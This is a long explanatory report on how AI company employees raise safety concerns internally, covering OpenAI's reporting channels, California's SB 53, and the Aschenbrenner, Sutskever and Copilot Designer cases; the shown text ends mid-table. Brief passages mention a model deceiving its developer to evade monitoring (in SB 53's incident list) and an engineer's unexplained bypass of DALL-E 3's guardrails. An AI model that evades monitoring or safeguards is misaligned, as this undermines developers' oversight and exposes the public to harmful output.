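# Documented cases of AI staff raising safety or security concerns internally

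## Routes for raising a concern inside an AI company

AI companies employ people to look for the dangers of AI. Some test new models to see whether they can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, some try to break a product before customers get it, and some review launches for legal or social harm. Other employees run into a problem while doing unrelated work. Some of these people have told a manager, a review body, a compliance office or the board that a product was dangerous, that security was weak or that the company had broken a safety promise. Publicly known cases include ones at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Google, Microsoft, Elon Musk's company xAI and the robot maker Figure AI. In most cases, the employee and the company disagree about what happened.

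An internal concern is a warning that an employee gives to someone inside the company who can act on it or pass it on. An internal channel is any route for delivering that warning. A leak goes to a journalist or another outsider without the company's permission. In a public resignation, the employee leaves and announces why. A report to a regulator goes to a public authority, and the law often protects the person who makes it. "Whistleblower" covers anyone who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation, whether inside or outside it, so many whistleblowers never speak in public.

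A company and its staff may disagree about whether a concern was raised internally or leaked. AI companies sometimes let independent evaluators test their models or examine their practices, and some staff communicate with these evaluators as part of their jobs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for such an evaluator. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers replied that their dealings with outsiders had never gone beyond their job mandates.

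### Five routes, and who can stop a release

The most common route is through management, from an employee's own manager up to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends normal working discussions for most safety concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. But an immediate manager can usually fix only the team's own work, and managers at every level above must pass a concern on before it reaches a chief executive who can hold back a product. These managers also set the employee's duties and prospects, so the person who hears the complaint may be the one best placed to take adverse action, meaning a dismissal, demotion, warning or other step that harms the employee.

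A launch review examines a product before release, and a research review examines a paper before publication. Employees can object as members of the review or bring evidence to it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the most severe risks. It applies OpenAI's safety framework, which is the company's published set of rules for testing models and deciding when a risk is too high to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation. These roles may have changed since, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach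 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Some companies also have a responsible-AI or compliance office separate from the product teams. Responsible-AI offices typically write standards on fairness and harm and advise teams on meeting them, while compliance offices look for breaches of law and company rules. At OpenAI, reports go to the Compliance team. If a report alleges misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. If a report raises an AI safety concern, Compliance staff instead consult experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may be satisfied and leave the decision alone, or they may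 take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and its policy does not give Compliance the power to stop a release.

How a report is classified matters most when an employee reports that the company has broken its own safety framework. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Whether the report leads to an investigation can therefore depend on a guess about intent, made before anyone has gathered the relevant facts.

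Reports to an anonymous hotline often reach the same office as reports made openly. OpenAI introduced its 24-hour Integrity Line, run by its Compliance team, in April 2024, according to the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*. The company says it cannot access metadata that would identify a caller. But the details of a report can still identify the caller, for example if it describes a meeting that only four people attended, and a report without those details may be too vague to investigate. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that Anthropic's published policy on the anonymous channel covers only breaches of that framework.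 Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not made public when AIWI wrote.

The board of directors can overrule the chief executive, so it can stop a release if a concern reaches it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee for this purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring, records that the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. Other descriptions give the committee less power. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave it authority to delay a launch "along with the full board", and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, spoke of an ability to "request delays" in remarks that SecurityWeek published. The signed agreement is the best guide to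 the committee's formal power. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, so how it uses that power is unknown. Under the 2026 policy, Compliance decides whether to escalate an employee's report to the committee.

Most of this detail comes from OpenAI because it publishes its rules. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic reported having private policies, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Staff at other companies may well have less guidance.

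### What California law requires

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States protect people who report lawbreaking. Many of the dangers that worry AI staff break no law, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026) argue that whistleblower laws therefore did little for employees who wanted to warn about such dangers. California filled part of the gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

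A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can anonymously report a danger or a breach of the act's rules for developers. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. Managers and compliance staff therefore cannot lawfully keep a qualifying report from the whole board for long. The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and it doesn't give anyone who receives a report the power to hold back a model.

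The process is open to a "covered employee", whom the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, that leads to death, injury or property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
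- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get round its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

A researcher who tests models for hacking ability would normally qualify, but an engineer on a consumer product who happens to find the same danger probably would not. Employees who don't qualify still have the right under general California law to report violations of the act.

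The range of dangers covered is also narrow. The employee must believe in good faith that the developer's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes an image generator that produces violent pictures, a chatbot that worsens one user's mental illness, and a robot that could injure the worker beside it.

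A breach of SB 53's rules for developers is a separate ground for a report, even without a catastrophic risk. Those rules require a large developer to follow its own published safety framework and forbid materially false statements about doing so. A report of noncompliance with the framework can therefore be a report of lawbreaking, which OpenAI's policy would class as misconduct. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The Attorney General's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but this was not a finding that OpenAI had broken one.

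SB 53 also forbids companies from retaliating against covered employees for raising concerns, and it sets a burden of proof for retaliation lawsuits. The protection applies when a covered employee tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The employee must also have "reasonable cause" for the concern, a stricter test than the good faith required for the anonymous process. From 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed.

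### Four questions for every case

The cases differ in almost every way, including the product, the danger, the company, and the seniority of the person who raised the concern. They can still be compared using four questions.

1. **Did the concern reach someone with authority?** Authority here means the power to stop or change the thing the employee complained about. A sympathetic manager without that power does not count, and neither does a hotline operator.
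2. **Did anyone investigate it?** An investigation involves someone who gathers documents and hears the people concerned, preferably someone with no stake in the answer. A meeting at which executives restate a decision is not one.
3. **Did anything change?** The company may have delayed a release, added a safeguard or rewritten a rule. A change that followed a warning may have had another cause, so the timing alone settles little.
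4. **What happened to the person?** Some stayed in their jobs, some resigned, and some lost their jobs for reasons that they and the company dispute.

A company can fix a flaw and still punish the employee who found it, or treat the employee well and ignore the warning. A company that investigates a concern properly and rejects it has not necessarily failed, since employees can be wrong about a danger.

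### Kinds of evidence

Emails, memos and issue-tracker tickets written at the time are the best evidence of what an employee said, when, and to whom. Their writers did not know about the later dispute, although a careful employee may have written with one in mind. They are weaker evidence of motive. Whoever releases them also chooses which ones to release, and a damning email can look different when read with the reply.

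Witnesses who lie under oath can be punished, and opposing lawyers can often question them. But their testimony still relies on memory, often of events years earlier, and witnesses on both sides have reputations or money at stake. A court complaint sets out what one party alleges, usually in the words of that party's lawyer, before a judge or jury has tested any of it. If the parties settle, a court may never decide who was right. The complaint still records the employee's version in enough detail for the company to answer it and for others to check it against documents.

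Interviews and press reports are often the only account of a meeting. Their value depends on how many people confirm the story and whether those people attended. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides may be describing the same reorganisation differently. Organisation charts from before and after July would help resolve this more than further quotations would.

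Company statements are good evidence of a company's official position and of any embarrassing facts they admit. For example, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models, which a company has little reason to invent. Statements about why someone lost a job are much less trustworthy, because the company has a legal interest in the answer and privacy rules may keep it from sharing its evidence. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They treat the case as part of a pattern in which staff cannot speak freely, but they also campaign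 for stronger whistleblower law. Without records from the weeks before she left, neither their interpretation nor the company's denial can establish why she was dismissed.

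## Concerns taken to OpenAI's board

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and its for-profit arm. The directors had a duty to the mission of safely creating artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do), not to shareholders. Three of the six directors also ran the company as its chief executive (Sam Altman), president (Greg Brockman) and chief scientist (Ilya Sutskever). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent, meaning they did not work there.

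The directors could dismiss Altman, but they relied on him and the other executives for most of what they knew. McCauley later testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the jury trial where the testimony was heard. Staff who went directly to a director could therefore give the board information it badly needed. At least three times in 2022 and 2023, information reached independent directors without passing through Altman.

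### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 as an early member of its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. That year he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or the most important research secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of members of OpenAI's leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful.

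By his account, OpenAI suffered a major security incident a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He did not describe the incident. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a staff forum. The Star's reprint of that report, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), cites two people familiar with the breach, who said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI. No customer or partner data had been stolen, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties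 to a foreign government.

The New York Times took this breach to be the incident Aschenbrenner had mentioned. That is probably right but not certain, because a footnote to Patel's transcript withdraws an earlier link to an item that was not the incident he meant. If he did mean the forum breach, management had already told the directors about it, and the new part of his memo was his assessment of the danger. The executives were reassured because the hacker seemed to be acting alone, while Aschenbrenner worried about what a government's hackers could take from a company with the same defences.

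He said he learned within days of writing to the directors that OpenAI's leadership was very unhappy with him. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he told Patel. His interview is the only source for this, and "apparently" suggests that he heard it from someone else. Human resources (HR) then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said an HR employee called worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

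If he is right about the order of events, the directors may have exposed him by acting on his memo. Outside directors cannot inspect a company's servers themselves, so they question the executives in charge, and an executive who is suddenly asked pointed questions about espionage will wonder who prompted them. The directors could have commissioned an outside security audit or asked for regular security reports, and presented either as routine. An anonymous memo might also have protected him, but OpenAI did not open its Integrity Line until April 2024, the month it dismissed him.

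He stayed at the company for months after the warning and was promoted, with praise from Sutskever. He kept pressing the leadership on security and its public commitments. During the board crisis of November 2023, described below, he was one of very few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return. He thought the directors had lost too much trust to carry on, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

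In spring 2024, a lawyer took Leopold Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that, he said, quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then interviewed some of his colleagues, searched his digital records and dismissed him.

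OpenAI told employees that Leopold Aschenbrenner had leaked information. The document at issue was a brainstorming paper, separate from the security memo, on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback more than six months earlier. He told Dwarkesh Patel that staff did this all the time. He also said that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon, which implied much the same dates. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not at first remembered who received the paper, and objected to some of his policy discussions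 with outsiders.

He said OpenAI told him that "this is a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. When Patel questioned him on this, he explained that OpenAI had meant the earlier HR warning. By his account, then, the leak alone would have brought a warning, and he was fired because he already had one. Many employers escalate penalties in this way, but whether the second penalty is fair depends on whether the first was. If HR warned him merely for writing to directors, OpenAI punished him for using an internal channel, whatever one thinks of the leak.

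OpenAI did not respond when Transformer, an AI policy publication, asked for comment on the interview reported in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. She did not mention the HR warning, the questions about loyalty or what OpenAI told him when it dismissed him. Her statement and his account may both be literally true if the company distinguishes between his security concerns and his decision to take them to the board. A court hearing a retaliation claim would ask how far the memo contributed to the dismissal, and the best evidence would be the written warning and any notes of the dismissal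 meeting.

Other sources support the outline of Aschenbrenner's story: he wrote to the board about security, a hacker breached the forum in early 2023, and OpenAI dismissed him, giving leaking as the reason. His interview is the only source for the first readers' praise, the HR warning and its wording, the lawyer's questions, and the link between the memo and the dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Zvi concluded that if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext, but he reminded readers that they had heard only one side.

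Aschenbrenner had reason to want attention because he was launching an investment fund. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) described the interview as tied to that launch. But speaking also cost him money. He told Patel that he was just short of the date when his first OpenAI shares would vest, that the company still offered him shares worth close to $1 million if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and that he refused. The interview appeared in the same week as an open letter in which current and former AI staff asked for the freedom to warn the public.

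Aschenbrenner's colleagues have mixed memories of him. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had pushed forward a stalled proposal for marking AI-generated text. A current OpenAI researcher remembered him as alarmingly willing to "piss off the higher-ups". Two people said they had heard him tell another company's chief executive at a party how many AI chips OpenAI had. He and the executive both deny it, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark played no part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Managers may have wanted him gone because he was blunt, or they may have used his bluntness as an excuse.

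It is also unclear whether the memo improved security. Aschenbrenner said that executives repeatedly called security their first priority but didn't treat it that way when it needed serious resources. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. By then the company had also been through the hack, a change of directors and considerable public criticism, any of which could explain why it created the committee.

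### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and its largest partner, Microsoft, had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance or the users' knowledge. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* covers their findings. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test.

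McCauley heard about the test informally from a staff member after a board meeting. Altman had not told the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. What Altman knew at the time is less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it while it was happening. These can both be true if OpenAI knew of the proposal but not that its partner had gone ahead. Altman could not have been hiding the test if he did not yet know about it, but if he did know, he left the directors unaware of a failure in the process that was supposed to assure them that releases were safe.

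McCauley could do little about the test itself, because it had already taken place and Microsoft had run it on its own search engine. The directors could still ask Altman why they had not heard about it, insist that management report every skipped review in future, and check whether other things they had been told about the joint board were true. In winter 2022 Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

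The remark was useful in a way the staff member may not have foreseen. One undisclosed test could be a busy executive's oversight, but it looked more like part of a pattern after the wrong figure for approvals and the directors' surprise discovery that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. The remark also carried less risk for the staff member than Aschenbrenner's memo did for him, because it left no document for management to trace. No public account names the person or records any punishment. But a spoken remark is weaker evidence than a memo, since a director who wants to challenge the chief executive with it has only a memory of a conversation.

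### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

The third body of information came from the top of the company, when Sutskever began confiding his worries about Altman to the independent directors in 2023. Toner later testified that this was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). After some discussions, one or more of the directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

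These details come from sworn evidence in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, brought against the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025. When asked what action he had thought appropriate about Altman, he answered, "Termination" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). At the trial in May 2026, he said that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and confirmed that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least that long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

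Sutskever was a director himself and could raise concerns with the board directly, but he took more precautions than Aschenbrenner had. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". If the chief scientist thought it unsafe to let the chief executive know he was talking to the board, junior employees were unlikely to feel safer doing so.

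But the secrecy also weakened the evidence. One part of the memo, directly about safety, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, and OpenAI's joint safety board (DSB). Under a heading accusing Altman of lying to Murati, Sutskever described what Altman had supposedly told her about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on the DSB. Musk's lawyers later argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. But Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and at his deposition he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had also repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to another executive, but Sutskever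 never asked that executive about it.

None of this shows that the accusations were false. Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view, only the importance of first-hand knowledge, and he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". Before acting, the directors could have asked Kwon what he had said and checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had a review on file, or hired an outside law firm to do both. But each of these steps would have involved people who worked for Altman, and Sutskever had warned the directors that Altman would shut the discussions down if he found out. They had to choose between getting better evidence and keeping the secrecy they thought they needed to act freely.

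In recorded testimony, Murati also said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. McCauley described repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz also found memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and described the collected documents as an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations.

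Altman disputed this account at the trial. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board". He called himself honest and trustworthy, attributed some of the trouble to "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. OpenAI's lawyers attacked the directors' competence and independence. They asked Sutskever how often Toner and McCauley had come to the office, and about Toner's indirect connections with people at Anthropic. They also raised an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that it had praised Anthropic, and said that publishing it had been close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he had told Altman that he supported removing Toner, who would later receive his memo, from the board.

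In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so it never had to decide whom to believe. The witnesses did testify under oath. Sutskever now runs a rival AI company, but he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage it.

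### Altman's removal and return

In November 2023 Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been candid with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company the same day. By the next morning a backup company called Phoenix was taking shape at Altman's house, according to Farnam Street's summary of an interview with Brockman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Fortune (2025) described a mass revolt among the staff, and Microsoft also pressed the board to take Altman back, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

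At a meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her position has some logic, because directors who owe their duty to a mission rather than to investors must be willing, in an extreme case, to let the company fail. Otherwise, anyone who can threaten its survival can overrule them. Sutskever could imagine such a case but did not think this was one. The remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered other directors as supportive, but Toner has publicly disputed that, as Marketing AI Institute reported.

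Later that week the directors relented and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). By then Sutskever had expressed regret and voted for the reinstatement. He left OpenAI in 2024. Murati, who briefly served as chief executive during the crisis, has also left.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. But the dismissal could last only if enough staff were willing to work under someone else and Microsoft did not offer them jobs. The directors had told staff and Microsoft little beforehand. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they failed to persuade executives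 and employees that he should be replaced. They had assembled their evidence in secret, so they were asking people who knew nothing about it to trust them. Publishing the memo would also have been risky, because anyone at the company could have pointed out that its author had not checked some of his claims. Sutskever told lawyers that the process had been rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters.

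It is uncertain how far the revolt reflected the staff's real opinion. Aschenbrenner said he had felt pressure to sign the letter. Zvi argued that if employees signed to protect themselves, a 95% signature rate is weak evidence of what they believed. That is a fair caution, but one man's experience is not enough to establish how many others felt the same pressure. Many may have wanted Altman back, or feared that the company would collapse without him. The directors faced the same threat to the company that week whether or not the signatures were sincere.

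After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the crisis. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. This counts against the popular story that the directors had discovered a dangerous model. It does less to answer McCauley's complaint that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports has no sure way of knowing whether a product is safe, even if no particular product has alarmed it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how the firm weighed that complaint without reading the full review, and the board that commissioned it was created by the settlement that brought Altman back.

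The change of directors also mattered to staff with concerns. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new members lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Aschenbrenner has not named the directors who received his memo. But by the time OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, two of the previous year's three independent directors had left and Altman was back in charge, so an employee who had relied on a friendly director for protection would have had good reason to feel vulnerable.

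In the months after the crisis, OpenAI published preparedness rules under which Altman and his leadership team decided whether to release a new system and the board could reverse their decision, according to The Edge Singapore. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release came later. The board may find it easier to hold back one model than to dismiss a chief executive, because it is a much smaller step and less likely to make staff walk out. But the directors still have to learn that something is wrong. Under those first rules, the preparedness team would write a monthly report, which the Safety Advisory Group would analyse before it went to Altman and the board. If an employee thought the report had left out a danger or a skipped review, the surest way to tell the directors was still to approach one of them in person.

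## The Microsoft engineer who reported Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, tried to get an image generator withdrawn, first inside the company and then outside it, and kept copies of his dated letters. The main record is his *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board to which he attached most of the others. The letters contain only his account of how Microsoft responded.

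Jones was a principal software engineering lead who worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers. He was concerned about Copilot Designer, which generates images from written prompts. Microsoft launched it in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator and began running it on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, that autumn. Jones had no part in building it and tested it in his own time.

### From a bug report to a public letter

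Jones began his tests in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024). Around the end of the month he found what he called a security vulnerability, which let him bypass some of the guardrails meant to stop DALL-E 3 from producing harmful images. On 1 December he reported it to his leadership team, who told him to file it with Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents.

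He received a reply the same day and later shared it with GeekWire. The person handling the report explained that the system's staff monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that his report did not seem to affect either. They suggested that he send feedback through OpenAI's website, and closed the case. The decision makes some sense, because a flaw that allows the public to make violent pictures does not give intruders access to Microsoft's systems. But the person did not refer him to anyone at Microsoft responsible for the image generator's output.

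Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and received no reply. He had kept testing in the meantime and had come to believe that the problem was bigger than one flaw, because DALL-E 3 had learned from harmful material and filters added afterwards could not make it safe. He had no inside knowledge of the training data, and OpenAI said it had worked to filter out the most explicit sexual and violent content.

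On 14 December Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn to Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the OpenAI board that had taken over after Altman's return a few weeks earlier. He urged them to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately, in OpenAI's own products and in the service through which other companies used it, and to review every stage of its development. He wrote that the opinions were his own and not Microsoft's. He mentioned the flaw but did not explain how to exploit it.

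Jones promptly told Microsoft about the letter he had posted. His manager then told him that the legal department demanded he delete it, and that he must do so without waiting for an email explaining why, which would follow. Jones took the letter down. He says that the email never came, though he repeatedly asked for an explanation over the next month, and that the legal department refused to deal with him directly. He knows of the demand only through his manager. Microsoft did not deny the demand in the statements that GeekWire published.

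The lawyers may have had a defensible reason, since security researchers usually give a company weeks or months to fix a flaw before publicising it, and Jones had given OpenAI five days. Or they may have wanted to avoid bad press, as Jones suspected. He also saw a conflict of interest between OpenAI's nonprofit mission and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and had an observer on its board. He never learned whether Microsoft had passed his letter on to OpenAI.

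### Senators, colleagues and the FTC

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. The technology news site 404 Media traced them to online groups whose members used Microsoft's Designer software. On 30 January Jones wrote to two US senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, to Representative Adam Smith and to Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He described Microsoft's "efforts to silence" him and attached the deleted letter. He asked them to look into the risks of image generators and proposed a government system for AI staff to report dangers without fear of retaliation. He presented the Swift images as the kind of abuse he had warned about, but did not show that anyone had used his technique to make them.

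Microsoft replied through the press that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended them to Jones so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones responded by releasing the message that had closed his Report It Now case. He added that, as of 5 p.m. that day, nobody from Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

In February he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 14 February he raised the issue inside Microsoft again, asking the company on an internal forum called Senior Leader Connection to take Copilot Designer off the market while it fixed the product. He repeated what the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said about the Swift images: "we have to act". The post received more than 70,000 views.

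Jones had also been writing to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's description of its internal governance, places this office directly under the board of directors. Jones found an email address that reached five employees. He received no tracking number, knew of no deadline for a reply and saw no sign that anyone watched the inbox around the clock. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him in a meeting that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's managers. If that is right, an office directly under the board had no working way to get reports to the people who could fix the tool. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's well-developed system for handling cyberattacks.

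Jones said the product team received more than 1,000 complaints a day through its feedback tools and that he had been told it lacked the staff to investigate them fully, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

Microsoft gave its fullest answer in March, in a statement to TechTarget for *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI*. It said again that it had recommended its internal channels. It added that it had arranged meetings for Jones with product leaders and responsible-AI staff, and had encouraged him to create an anonymous ID so that engineers could find his prompts and try to reproduce the results. Jones agrees that he met the managers responsible. If he was right that nobody had contacted him by 30 January, these meetings took place only after he had written to politicians.

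On 6 March he sent two more letters. One went to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The other went to the Microsoft board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, with a link to more than 200 images that he considered harmful.

### What he asked for

Jones first asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer. When the company refused, he suggested that it at least warn users and change the Android app's age rating.

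| Request | Whom he asked | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend DALL-E 3 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI kept it available |
| Withdraw Copilot Designer until it was safer | Microsoft's managers | Microsoft refused |
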